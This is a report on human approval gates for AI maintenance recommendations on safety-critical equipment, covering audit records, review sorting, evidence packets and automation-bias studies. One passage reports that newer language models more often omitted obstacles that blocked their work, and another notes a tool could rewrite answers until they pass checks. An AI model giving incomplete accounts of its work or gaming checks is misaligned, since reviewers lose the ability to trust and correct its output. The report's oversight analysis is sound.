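# Human approval of AI maintenance recommendations for safety-relevant equipment, and the records an audit needs

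## What a review gate is and where it sits in maintenance work

Airlines, power companies and process plants maintain their equipment to documented routines, because a broken turbine blade or a burst pressure vessel can kill people. Many of them now use AI software that analyzes sensor data and repair histories and proposes what to do next, such as inspecting a bearing, replacing a pump or leaving a valve until the next shutdown. In this report, a recommendation means any such proposal, including one to change an inspection interval or to do nothing.

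A review gate is a point in a workflow that an AI recommendation cannot pass until a reviewer has decided on it. The reviewer is a technician, inspector or engineer with the authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Until the reviewer decides, the recommendation cannot send a job to the hangar or change a maintenance interval.

Some designers use the word "gate" more loosely. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a question-answering system for industrial equipment with a software "safety gate". The software checks a language model's answers against stored sensor facts and risk thresholds, forwards those that pass to the maintenance system, and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. The checks seem worth having, because experts found severe overclaims in 28% of answers from a language model alone and in 2% from the full system. But a wrong recommendation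 that passes the checks can become a job without anyone reading it, so the safety gate is not a review gate in the sense used here.

### From a sensor reading to a signed release

A maintenance job runs through detection, recommendation, work order, work, inspection and release to service. AI is now used in some form at most of these stages.

AI has been used longest in detection. Engineers at the engine maker GE Aerospace's monitoring centres in Cincinnati and Shanghai watch engine data around the clock, according to AIN's *GE Aerospace Expands Scope of Artificial Intelligence Support* (2024). In a 2025 fact sheet, GE Aerospace credits AI and machine learning with recommendations that come 60% earlier, a 45% rise in detection rates and half as many false alerts. These are the company's own figures and they span a decade, during which sensors and procedures may also have improved.

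A detection becomes a recommendation when the software attaches an action to it. Boeing's Airplane Health Management service reports faults and predictive alerts with recommended corrective actions before the aircraft lands, so the maintenance team can have parts and people waiting.

The work order comes next. It authorises and describes a maintenance job, and it is stored in the maintenance management system, the software that holds equipment histories and issues work orders (engineers often call it a CMMS, for computerised maintenance management system). *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) lists the typical contents of a work order as the equipment, the problem, the priority and the estimated and actual labour hours. Zhou and Patel built an agent that turns alerts and anomalies into recommended work orders, using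 data from 11 chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. People had typed the old work orders by hand, and the entries were full of jargon, sometimes incomplete and had no failure codes. Before they could analyse the history properly, Zhou and Patel had to create 137 codes with a language model's help and label the old work orders with them. A reviewer who reads that a compressor has failed three times may therefore be relying on labels added long after the repairs.

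A work order requires a good deal of preparation before the work begins. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) divided nuclear plant work into screening, scoping, planning, scheduling, execution and post-execution, and found that planning alone accounts for over 42% of the total cost. This helps explain why operators have started using AI in planning. At the US operator Southern Nuclear, staff have used an AI agent since June 2025 to search past operating experience while they prepare work packages (the instructions and supporting documents for a job), and planners use another to add the relevant safety information. This account comes from *AI at work* by Burkett (2025), who works in the company's external affairs department, and it includes no measurement of whether the packages improved.

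GE Aerospace has an AI tool for the inspection stage of turbine blade maintenance. Technicians photograph the blades inside the engine, and the tool guides them on which images to review. GE Aerospace says this halves the inspection time to about an hour and a half. AviTrader (2025) reported that the company was extending the tool to narrowbody engines in early 2025, after three years of use on the GEnx widebody engine.

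The last stage is release to service, a signed statement that the work was done properly and the equipment may be used again. In the US, this is a separate step from inspection. The repair-station rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires an inspector to examine the article and find it airworthy with respect to the work performed before the station may certify it. Software does not sign the release in any of the deployments described here.

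### From advising to acting

Products differ in how much of the decision they leave to a person, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI into levels on roughly that basis. IBM's Condition Insight is at the advisory end of this range. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Ordinary code first condenses work orders, meter readings and known failure modes into a packet of evidence. A language model then uses that packet to write a summary and recommendations and to put the equipment into a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". Fixed rules independently work out the category, and the software compares the two results.

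IBM ran the system on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. It helped practitioners choose what to look at, and they overrode it mostly because of local knowledge or a pending operational change. In an early-access version inside a maintenance management system, the recommendations were advisory and triggered no automated actions. Given work orders and basic equipment data, the language model agreed with IBM's fixed rules 68% of the time when the prompt was general and 89% when the prompt spelled out the criteria. These figures don't measure how often the model would agree with what a technician found on opening the machine.

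Practitioners told the IBM team that gathering the evidence on one asset by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The software produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds, so a plant that adopts such a tool can expect many more recommendations than before, with the same number of people to review them.

The advisory arrangement may not last. IBM added support for Condition Insight to its Maximo maintenance software on 24 December 2025 (IBM, 2025), and its product announcement promises that the AI will "soon" create or update work orders automatically "with minimal user intervention". IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant* describes an assistant in version 9.2 that can already change a work order's status or create a follow-up work order on a plain-language command. Oracle's *AI Agent* documentation series describes a similar Maintenance Work Order Builder, which creates and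 updates work orders and can close completed tasks.

In these examples a user still types the request, which gives some protection. But a user who asks an assistant to "sort out the alerts on pump A1" has not reviewed what the assistant then does. The gate has to block the actions themselves until someone approves them, because an approval button on the recommendation screen is not enough if an assistant can reach the same work order by another route and change its due date.

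### The engine example

The following case is invented, and it serves as the running example.

An AI tool reads oil-debris and vibration data from engine 2 of an airliner that flies 8 hours a day. Metal particles in the oil can be an early sign of wear in bearings or gears, so the tool recommends a borescope inspection within 50 flight hours. A borescope is a thin camera that a technician feeds into the engine through a small port to inspect it without taking it apart. The approved maintenance data, meaning the manuals, limits and procedures that the regulator or manufacturer requires the work to follow, allow only 25 flight hours at that reading. The reviewer keeps the inspection but shortens the deadline to 25 flight hours.

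The tool correctly recommended an inspection inside the engine, but the time it allowed works out to a little over six days of flying, and the manual allows a little over three. This error is easy to miss because a reviewer who asked only whether an inspection was sensible would have said yes.

### Three approvals that are easy to confuse

People in a maintenance organisation say "approved" about at least three different decisions.

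| Approval | What the person decides | In the engine example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a recommendation | Whether the action is warranted, and by when | The reviewer accepts the borescope inspection and sets the limit at 25 flight hours |
| Authorising a work order | Whether the job, as described, may go ahead | A planner issues the job with the right engine, procedure and deadline |
| Certifying completed work | Whether the work meets the requirements and the equipment may return to use | An authorised mechanic signs for the finished inspection |

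Different people often make these decisions, sometimes in different companies. Aircraft IT's *MRX Systems unifies CAMO, MRO and Operations in a single digital flow* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the organisation that manages an aircraft's airworthiness issues the work order, and a separate maintenance firm does the work and sends back the release data. The signers also have different information. The reviewer has seen the debris trend but perhaps not the job instructions, and the mechanic who signs at the end may never have seen the trend.

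Under the US maintenance-record rule in the eCFR, a mechanic's signature constitutes approval for return to service "only for the work performed". Suppose the reviewer's change gets lost and the work order goes out with the original 50 hours on it. Technicians carry out the inspection correctly at hour 40, and the mechanic signs. The signature is valid for the inspection, but nobody has approved the 15 hours the engine flew beyond the manual's limit. An auditor who looked only at the release would find nothing wrong.

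A reviewer's acceptance of a recommendation does not specify which procedure the technician should follow, and it is not evidence of how the work was later done. A work order shows only that someone issued a job, and it may not show that anyone authorised the job beforehand. Another guide in Oracle's *AI Agent* series describes a Postmaintenance Work Recorder that creates the work order when the technician reports the finished task. This is a sensible convenience for small repairs, but an auditor should not treat such a work order as evidence of prior authorisation.

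An airline's release covers more than the job itself. Under the airline rule, which CustomsMobile reproduced in February 2026, the release must certify that the work followed the airline's manual, that an authorised person inspected whatever required inspection, and that "no known condition exists that would make the airplane unairworthy". A mechanic might change a brake on the example aircraft while the engine recommendation is still waiting for review. The debris reading does not by itself ground the aircraft, since the manual allows 25 more hours. But after an accident, it could be disputed whether a warning in a queue was "known" to the mechanic who signed for the brake. It would be safer to show pending recommendations to whoever signs.

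When the AI recommends no action and the reviewer agrees, only one of the three approvals takes place, because there is no work order to authorise and no finished work to certify. The decision at the gate is then the only human decision, and there is no later sign-off at which someone could catch a mistake.

### What a gate can and cannot do

A gate can stop a wrong action before it takes effect, as it does with the 50-hour limit, and it can establish who made the decision. Companies already say that people decide; GE Aerospace, for instance, says on its *AI in Action* page that "human experts ultimately make the final decisions". With a gate, the software enforces that promise and an outsider can check it. A gate should not put all the blame on the reviewer. In a legal interpretation about ordinary maintenance, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that a mechanic who approves improperly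 performed work is not solely responsible for it, and that others who contributed may be held responsible too. The same reasoning seems to apply to the people who configured the AI tool or supplied its data. A gate also depends on reviewers checking carefully, because they can slip into accepting whatever the software proposes, which is known as over-reliance or automation bias.

A review gate cannot catch a fault that the AI never raised. If the debris sensor on engine 2 had failed, or the model had scored the reading as normal, the reviewer would have had no recommendation to decide on. This gap can grow as companies hand more of the early sorting to AI. In nuclear plants, staff file condition reports about anything that looks wrong, and a committee screens them. The consultancy ScottMadden describes AI that classifies these reports and passes only the exceptions to people, and it asks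 whether the committee still needs to see every report. It may not need to, but then a serious report that the AI classified as routine would never reach a gate. Scheduled inspections are one of the few protections against this, because they go ahead whether or not any software has raised an alarm. Zhou and Patel point out that fixed schedules cause unnecessary downtime and miss emerging faults, and they favour maintenance based on the equipment's measured condition. However, an operator who drops scheduled inspections for that reason also loses some that were catching faults the AI missed.

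## Choosing which recommendations need approval and who may give it

Since an AI tool can produce more recommendations than the qualified staff can read carefully, the operator has to choose which ones need approval. The best basis for choosing is what would happen if the recommendation were wrong. The same software may recommend reordering air filters and leaving a cracked pipe until next year, both in the same format, but only a mistake about the pipe is likely to hurt anyone.

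### Sorting by the consequences of a mistake

Safety engineers should do the sorting in advance, for each combination of equipment and action, and ordinary code should apply their rules. If the AI tool decided which of its own recommendations needed review, that decision would be one more AI output that nobody had checked. For each combination, the engineers answer these questions:

1. If the operator follows the recommendation and it is wrong, could the mistake hurt someone?
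2. Could the operator undo the action before the harm occurs?
3. Would a later independent check catch the error in time?

Engineers can easily assume too much of the later check, so they should have to name it. The check must already be scheduled, happen before the error can cause harm, cover that particular error, and be done by someone who does not rely on the same AI output. In the engine example, the mechanic's signature on the finished inspection would not count because it does not cover the deadline.

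| Recommendation | Could a mistake hurt someone? | Can the operator undo it in time? | Which later check would catch it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder filters for an office air conditioner | No | Yes | Stock count | No gate, occasional sampling |
| Replace a worn bearing in a plant's cooling pump | Yes | Yes | Test run with vibration readings before the pump returns to use | Short review |
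| Inspect engine 2 within 50 flight hours | Yes | Yes, by shortening the deadline before hour 25 | None | Full review |
| Leave a corroded pressure vessel until a shutdown in two years | Yes | No, unless the plant stops early | None | Full review and a second person |

Any AI recommendation that could lead to someone being hurt needs human approval before anyone acts on it. In a short review, the reviewer confirms the equipment, the action and the later check that would catch a mistake. In a full review, the reviewer also compares the recommendation with the original readings and the approved maintenance data. A second person joins the review when the operator cannot undo the action and no later check would catch a mistake.

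When the engineers don't know an answer, they should assume the worse one. The details of a case, such as missing data or a recent repair, can move a recommendation to a stricter approval route but should never move it to a laxer one. Otherwise, a recommendation could avoid the approval it needs because the AI tool gave a plausible explanation.

### Deferrals, longer intervals and "no action"

In many cases, wrongly deferring a repair is riskier than doing an unnecessary one, because a deferral keeps people away from the machine while the fault grows. An unnecessary repair costs money and carries some danger, since technicians can damage parts while getting access to others. But it also brings a technician to the machine, who may notice that the suspect part is fine or that something else is wrong. Operators may overlook this and require approval only for repairs, because most people think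 of approval as permission to do something.

Wrongly approving a longer inspection interval affects every engine it covers, in every inspection cycle. For example, if an operator extends an inspection from every 500 flight hours to every 750 on 40 engines, each engine flies 250 more hours between inspections, which adds up to 10,000 engine hours per cycle across the fleet.

Aviation has lists of safety-critical work, but an operator can't simply copy them to decide which AI recommendations need approval. EASA defines a critical maintenance task as one where an error "during its performance" could directly endanger flight safety. The US rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Subpart J Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* similarly requires inspectors to check at least the items that could endanger the aircraft "if not performed properly". Both definitions cover work done badly,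 but they don't obviously cover work left undone because a model recommended waiting.

A monitoring tool that scores every engine after every flight produces thousands of normal results, and nobody could review them all. A "no action" recommendation should therefore need approval only when it would close an alert, postpone a scheduled task or let equipment run past a limit. For the remaining normal results, the operator has to rely on testing the model and keeping scheduled inspections.

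### EASA's corrosion and damage cases

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) works through two maintenance uses of AI to illustrate how its guidance would apply. Neither example is a trial with results. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026.

Airlines now inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they adjust periodically according to how much they find. One case EASA imagines is a model that estimates the corrosion in each area of each individual aircraft. It would use the temperatures, rain, de-icing fluids and pollutants the aircraft had been exposed to, the cargo it had carried, such as seafood, and the findings on other aircraft. Airlines would inspect heavily exposed aircraft earlier and could justify inspecting lightly exposed ones later, which saves money and avoids damage from opening up the structure.

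EASA observes that people can always override such a system, because they can inspect an aircraft without a request from the software or reject a request that it makes. But they are less likely to inspect without a request than to reject one, because when the software moves an inspection to next year, nobody has a reason to look today. The model would also learn from inspection findings, so if it wrongly postponed inspections of one area, it would receive less of the evidence that could correct it.

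The corrosion case also helps explain EASA's AI levels, which depend on how much authority the software has:

- At Level 1A, the software gathers or analyses information. A weekly report on the estimated corrosion in each aircraft would be at this level.
- At Level 1B, the software helps a person choose what to do. EASA puts a warning that an area has reached an alert threshold here, because it prompts the engineer to consider an inspection.
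- At Level 2, the software can carry out actions under human oversight. At Level 2A, the person can check every decision and step in on every action. At Level 2B, the software takes some decisions with relative independence, and the person can still intervene. A corrosion tool that moved inspections in the schedule itself, while an engineer watched and could reverse each change, would presumably be at Level 2A.

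Level 2A also includes software that automatically carries out a decision after a person has made it. An AI tool that automatically issues the work order once the reviewer clicks "approve" may therefore be at Level 2A, even though the approval step worked as intended. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

EASA's levels are a poor guide to which recommendations need approval. EASA assigns Level 1A, the lowest level in Issue 02, to the version of the corrosion tool that only informs the engineer, but a wrong estimate from it could lead an engineer to inspect a weakened structure too late. By 2026, EASA had added a Level 0 for automated information processing with no link to decision-making. The corrosion tool would not belong there, because engineers would use its estimates to plan inspections.

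In EASA's other case, an inspector heats part of an aircraft's structure and photographs it with an infrared camera. Trapped water and separated layers conduct heat differently, so they show up in the image. The AI marks suspicious areas and classifies the damage. The inspector then decides whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a deeper inspection or repair before the aircraft flies. The inspector still signs, and EASA classifies this as Level 1B.

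EASA hopes AI will make inspections more consistent, since much of this work happens at night and people's attention varies. But it also warns that inspectors who trust the system may check less thoroughly when it classifies a detail as harmless. Many such inspections are meant to find a crack before it reaches a critical size, so missing a defect can have serious consequences. A "no defect" result is effectively a recommendation to take no action, and it should require human approval for the same reasons.

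### Why the model's confidence is a poor sorting rule

IndustryAssetEQA's software safety gate, which works partly by sending only low-confidence recommendations to a person, illustrates the problem with this convenient approach.

Shyalika and colleagues give the formula that their risk estimator uses for confidence:

c = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, |r − 0.5| / 0.5)

Here r is the estimated probability of failure before any maintenance. The confidence is the larger of r and 1 − r, so it is 0.5 when r is 0.5 and 0.98 when r is either 0.02 or 0.98. It measures only how far the estimate lies from an even chance. It does not reflect whether the sensor worked, whether the model was trained on data from similar equipment or how often its past estimates were right. A failed sensor that gave healthy-looking readings could produce a recommendation to keep monitoring with 98% confidence.

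The paper's sample outputs include two answers about the same machine over the same 24 hours, both with a confidence of 1.0. One lists vibration analysis and balancing among its recommended actions, which suits a fault in the rotor or bearings. The other describes a pressure problem in which vibration stays near normal, and recommends checking valves for sticking and filters for blockage. Both sets of recommendations might be worth following, but they are based on different diagnoses, and an approval gate that checked only confidence would pass both.

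Better calibration would help only up to a point. Even if recommendations with 98% confidence were right 98% of the time, 20 out of 1,000 would be wrong, and the operator could not tell from the confidence score whether those 20 concerned air filters or pressure vessels. The operator therefore has good reason to add a review when confidence is low, but not to skip one when it is high.

### What software should reject before a person sees it

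Some errors don't need a person's judgement, and software should stop them before they take up a reviewer's time. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful approach to this. It tests the advice language models give to industrial plant operators, and it judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A language model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still propose an action that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect sensor. It may also miss the fault but sensibly recommend holding the process steady until someone has checked.

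ADMITBench first turns the advice into a structured record with the action, the evidence, the authority that the system has and the fallback if the action fails. The record must then pass five checks:

- The record is complete and its references are valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
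- The procedures and the system's authority allow the action.
- The action has no unacceptable physical consequences over a set period.

A record that fails any of these checks is ineligible and gets no overall score. Among eligible records, ADMITBench gives 20% of the score to how well the action fits procedures and authority. If it used the same weights for every record, an action that nobody was allowed to take could score zero on this part and still get 80% overall with full marks on the rest. In the engine recommendation, for example, the diagnosis is reasonable, but the deadline breaks the manual's limit.

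ADMITBench also accepts deferrals ("verify", "hold" and "escalate") as proper actions when the evidence is weak or the system lacks authority, but they have to pass the same checks as any other action. The people who set up the test for a plant fix the period over which it examines the consequences, so the AI system can't make a delay look safe by considering only the next hour.

ADMITBench offers a sound design for checks but does not show how many bad recommendations they would stop. Misra and colleagues released it with test cases for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and they have published no results for any model. The quality of each verdict also depends on the procedures and limits that engineers have entered.

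There is more evidence on IndustryAssetEQA's checks, which include confirming that the records an answer cites exist. When Shyalika and colleagues removed the requirement to cite evidence, the average pass rate on structure, cited evidence and diagnosis fell from 89% to 19%. With the full system, about one answer in ten still failed on structure, and about one in ten on cited evidence. These were offline tests on benchmark data, but they suggest that a plant would regularly have to reject answers.

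Based on these designs, the software in front of a review gate should reject a recommendation if:

- it names equipment that doesn't exist or cites records that the software cannot find
- the readings are too old, or come from a sensor with a known fault
- the equipment is of a type that the model was not trained or tested for
- the deadline or interval exceeds a limit in the approved maintenance data
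- the tool has no authority to propose the action
- it contradicts another open recommendation for the same equipment

The check on limits works only if the operator has the limits in machine-readable form. In the engine example, the limit is in a manual that the software can't interpret, so the 50-hour deadline reaches the reviewer. The check for unfamiliar equipment also needs care. IndustryAssetEQA's risk estimator ignores, without warning, any proposed change to a feature it doesn't recognize, so a user who asked about an unfamiliar repair could see an unchanged risk and conclude that the repair was pointless.

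When the software rejects a recommendation, it must keep the warning behind it. If it only threw out the 50-hour deadline, nobody would know about the metal particles in the oil. The software should send the alert to a person with a note that the tool produced no valid recommendation. It should also limit how many times the tool can try again, because a tool that keeps rewriting its answer until it passes may fix the wording without fixing the mistake.

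### How thorough a review must be

A review can also affect how much testing the tool itself needs. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that AI tools may not require qualification, the process of establishing that a tool is reliable enough for its use, if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The proposal is not yet a rule, and EASA does not specify how thorough the verification must be.

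The same question arose earlier in airborne software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper by a user group of two standards bodies, distinguishes tools that can introduce an error from tools that can only miss one. If a tool can introduce an error, someone must verify its output independently of the tool. If it can only miss an error, the verification must also confirm the activity that the tool replaced or reduced.

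For maintenance, this suggests that a review counts only if the reviewer checks the evidence independently of the AI. The reviewer of the engine recommendation has to open the manual and look at the original debris readings, because a summary written by the same tool could repeat the same mistake. For a "no defect" result on an infrared image, the inspector has to examine the whole image as if the AI had not looked at it, because checking only the areas the AI marked would not reveal defects it missed.

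An inspector who fully verifies the AI's output by re-examining every image saves little time, although the AI may still catch things that a tired person overlooks. "Fully" presumably means every output that people rely on for safety-related work, so an operator that reviews only a sample would still have to qualify the tool.

Qualifying a tool also takes work, and the amount varies widely. In the software standards that the Forum describes, the lightest level has 14 objectives and the most demanding has 76. Developers avoid qualifying some tools by checking the results later. For example, they use unqualified compilers because they test the finished software anyway. The named later check in the sorting procedure relies on the same reasoning, which holds only if the later test would expose the error.

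### Who may approve

Aviation has a well-developed model for deciding who can check safety-critical work. US airlines must designate certain items as required inspections, and under the rule in eCFR's *Required inspection personnel*, only people with appropriate certification, training, qualifications and authorisation may perform them. The differences between these requirements matter for a review gate because an engineer may understand turbine engines very well but lack authorisation for a particular engine type, or have the authorisation but no training in what the AI tool can get wrong.

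The airline must also keep a list of its inspectors by name, job title and the inspections they may perform, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, and it must tell each inspector in writing the limits of their authority. A review gate can use the same kind of list. The software looks up the equipment type and the proposed action and accepts a decision only from someone whose entry covers both. A reviewer might have authority over inspections but not over interval changes. A general "approver" role in the maintenance management system would be too broad, because it would let a pump specialist approve an engine deferral.

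The other main requirement is independence. RisingUp's copy of *Required inspection personnel* forbids people from inspecting their own work and puts inspectors under the control of an inspection unit. Under the eCFR, an organisation that does both required inspections and other maintenance must keep the two separate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires airlines to have procedures that stop anyone except supervisory personnel from overturning an inspector's decision.

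At a review gate, the reviewer should be someone who did not shape the AI tool's proposal. The engineer who set the tool's alert thresholds has a stake in them, and a planner who asked an assistant for a way to postpone a job has a stake in the answer, so neither should review the result. A manager responsible for keeping aircraft on schedule should not be able to overturn a rejection.

A reviewer who changes a recommendation is also proposing one. If the reviewer of the engine recommendation shortens the deadline from 50 hours to the manual's 25, a second person would add little, because the change is more cautious and the manual supports it. If a reviewer lengthened a deadline proposed by the tool, nobody independent would have checked the new one. The operator should require a second person to approve any change that makes the action less cautious. It should also require one for any action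 where it could not undo a mistake and no later check would catch it. A second person's approval cannot authorise going beyond the approved maintenance data.

The second person should have the same authorisation as the first and should record a decision before seeing the first person's. Otherwise, each may rely on the other to read carefully. If they disagree, the more cautious option should apply until someone with authority over both resolves the disagreement.

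### What the reviews cost

Requiring approval only for safety-relevant recommendations can reduce total review time while allowing more time for each important decision. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 recommendations a month. Reviewing all of them for 6 minutes each takes 100 hours. If the operator's sorting rules classify 150 as safety-relevant, reviewing only those for 20 minutes each takes 50 hours.

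These figures are illustrative, but practitioners told IBM that gathering the evidence by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. A reviewer with 6 minutes will therefore probably have to rely on the tool's summary, while one with 20 may have time to open the manual and the original readings. More time does not guarantee a better review, because the reviewer may still accept the summary without checking it.

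No one reviews the other 850 recommendations before they take effect, so a dangerous one can get through if the sorting rules misclassify it. Reviewers also lose the chance to notice patterns, such as a sensor that keeps causing pointless repairs, and the operator can't treat the 850 as verified when it decides whether the tool needs qualification.

Reviewers could use part of the time saved to check a sample. Examining a random 85 of the 850 for 20 minutes each would take about 28 hours and bring the total to 78. If the sorting rules had wrongly let through 17 safety-relevant recommendations, or 2% of the 850, the sample would have about an 83% chance of including at least one. Provided that the reviewers recognised it, the operator would probably learn within a month or two that its rules were failing, but around 15 of the 17 would still go ahead each month without review. Sampling can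 therefore reveal bad sorting rules, but it can't replace requiring approval for a dangerous type of recommendation.

If 30 of the 150 safety-relevant recommendations also needed a second person to review them for 20 minutes each, the operator would need another 10 hours. The total, including the sample, would be 88 hours, which is still less than the 100 hours needed for a quick look at every recommendation. If the operator doesn't have enough authorised people for this, it should have the tool make fewer recommendations or keep the existing maintenance schedule for some equipment. If it cut the reviews from 20 minutes to 6 instead, reviewers would still sign the recommendations but would skip most of the checking.

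## Showing the recommendation so that the reviewer can judge it

Even a reviewer with 20 minutes for a decision can't check much without the right evidence. The review packet, which is everything the reviewer sees for one decision, should make mistakes in the recommendation easy to find. It needs to include the evidence the AI tool relied on and any evidence that might contradict the recommendation.

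### What goes into the review packet

In the engine example, suppose engine 2 had flown 12,400 hours in total when the sensor took the debris reading. The packet would contain:

| Item | In the engine example | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Borescope inspection of engine 2 before hour 12,450 | An approval covers the deadline as well as the job |
| Original readings | Oil-debris and vibration readings from recent flights, with times and sensor names | A summary can repeat the tool's mistake |
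| Manual limit | The manual page for this debris reading, which allows 25 hours | The wrong deadline shows up only against this page |
| Equipment history | Earlier debris alerts, bearing repairs and what technicians found | A new alert soon after a repair may mean that the repair failed |
| Missing or old data | No vibration readings from the last two flights | "Vibration normal" might only mean that no readings arrived |
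| Alternatives | Inspect tonight, inspect before hour 12,425, take another oil sample first, or keep flying | The reviewer might otherwise consider only yes or no |
| Consequence of delay | Hour 12,425 is about three days away, and a failed bearing could shut down the engine in flight | It determines how long the decision itself can take |

The packet gives the deadline as a total on the engine's hour counter because "within 50 flight hours" could count from the sensor reading, the recommendation or the approval. If the manual counts from the sensor reading and the reviewer decides half a day later, the airliner has already flown about 4 of the allowed hours.

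The software in this example can't interpret the manual, but it can open the right page if an engineer has linked that page to this type of alert. The reviewer then reads the limit and types it in. If there is no link, the packet should show that the limit is missing, and the reviewer should have to look it up before approving anything.

Engineers should decide in advance which alternatives appear for each type of recommendation. If the AI tool chose them, it could leave out one that made its proposal look bad. The list should always include doing the job sooner. The description of the possible effects of delay should also come from the engineers' failure analysis.

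When the packet includes equipment history, it should mark any failure codes that someone added to old work orders years later, as with the chiller records. The reviewer can then open the original entry when a code matters.

The packet can also include an AI-written summary to help the reviewer find things quickly. The summary should be labeled as AI-written and come after the original evidence.

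### Why software should list the missing data

A language model's output doesn't reliably disclose what information the model lacked. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests of this, its two new models more often omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A newer model's output therefore doesn't necessarily disclose gaps in its evidence more reliably.

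OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Developers of a maintenance tool could try similar instructions. But OpenAI's tests did not involve maintenance, so they don't show how often a maintenance tool would leave something out, and a reviewer can't tell that something is missing by reading the tool's text alone.

Ordinary code can compile the list without relying on the model's account:

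1. For each type of recommendation, engineers list the inputs it should use and how old each one may be.
2. When a recommendation arrives, the code compares this list with the data that the tool actually received.
3. The code writes every missing, outdated or suspect input into the packet, in a field that the model cannot edit.

The debris reading is an essential input, so if it had been too old, the software would have rejected the recommendation before it reached the reviewer. The list in the packet covers inputs that the reviewer can decide without but would want to know about, such as the vibration readings from the last two flights. The model can also report uncertainty in a separate field. These reports may be useful, but an empty field shouldn't reassure anyone.

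The code can find only the gaps the engineers thought of. It would also count a sensor stuck at a plausible value as present and up to date. The original readings give the reviewer some protection against this, because a perfectly flat line over 30 flights looks odd to an experienced technician.

### Two earlier studies of maintenance decisions

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied several hundred technicians who made engine repair decisions for a large private fleet of heavy-duty trucks. A typical technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks, and each truck produced about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. In March 2020, the fleet bought an AI tool that alerted technicians when a truck had a high risk of breaking down. The tool used only data the technicians already had. It predicted breakdowns but did not recommend repairs, so the technicians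 still had to weigh the risk against the cost.

An alert raised the probability of an engine repair in the same week by 18.0 percentage points. The average weekly probability was 10.5%, so technicians took the alerts seriously but probably did not repair most of the flagged trucks that week.

Harris and Yellen also estimated how well technicians could tell which trucks would break down, using a measure called AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a technician considers a truck that is about to break down riskier than one that isn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The technicians' AUC rose from 0.598 without the tool to 0.704 with it. Harris and Yellen inferred the technicians' risk estimates from their repair decisions, using a model in which each technician compares the perceived risk of a breakdown with the cost of a repair.

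The estimated savings were $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of the maximum that better repair decisions could have saved. The savings came from repairs that technicians avoided when no alert appeared, and breakdowns were no less frequent than before. The fleet's managers had bought the tool to identify trucks at high risk, but it proved more valuable for identifying trucks at low risk.

This matters for safety-relevant equipment because the technicians evidently took the absence of an alert as a good sign. That is sensible for most truck repairs, and here it saved money, but on an aircraft engine the absence of an alert could also mean that a sensor has failed. Any screen that lists equipment without alerts should therefore show when the tool last received complete data for each item.

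The study is limited to one fleet and one tool, which was good at predicting breakdowns. It compares the six months before the tool arrived with a 20-month period that began a year after it arrived. The frequency of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly between the two periods. Harris and Yellen found signs that repairs had become more expensive in the meantime, which could have hidden the benefit, so they calculated the savings by simulating the tool's introduction with costs held constant. Their savings estimate depends on that simulation being right.

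The other study, *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021), tested whether people catch more of a tool's mistakes when they can see its reasoning. In 48 trials each, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The tool offered an answer in every trial and was wrong in 8 of the 48. It used the wrong measurements in 4 of those trials and gave the measurements the wrong weights in the other 4.

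The students saw four different displays in turn. The basic one showed sensor graphs and the probability of each state. Another added the weight the tool gave each measurement, a third added the tool's decision rules, and the last added both. The display had no significant effect on how often students rejected the wrong answers (p = 0.83, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 83% of the time). It also had no significant effect on their trust, workload or speed.

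The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Each student saw only two wrong answers with each display, for a total of 48 decisions per display. The odds of rejecting a wrong answer were 1.43 times as high with the weights as with the basic display, but given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4. The researchers also simplified the tool so that students could do the task, and they acknowledge that a less restricted version might have made the reasoning more useful.

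Other research also gives little reason to rely on explanations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. An explanation of the 50-hour deadline might describe the debris trend well without mentioning the manual. The manual page would take less space and let the reviewer see the mistake.

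### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, which means refusing correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives definitions that an operator could use, covering only cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's. In those cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the person doesn't switch to. Calculating either rate requires a record of the person's answer before they saw the AI's.

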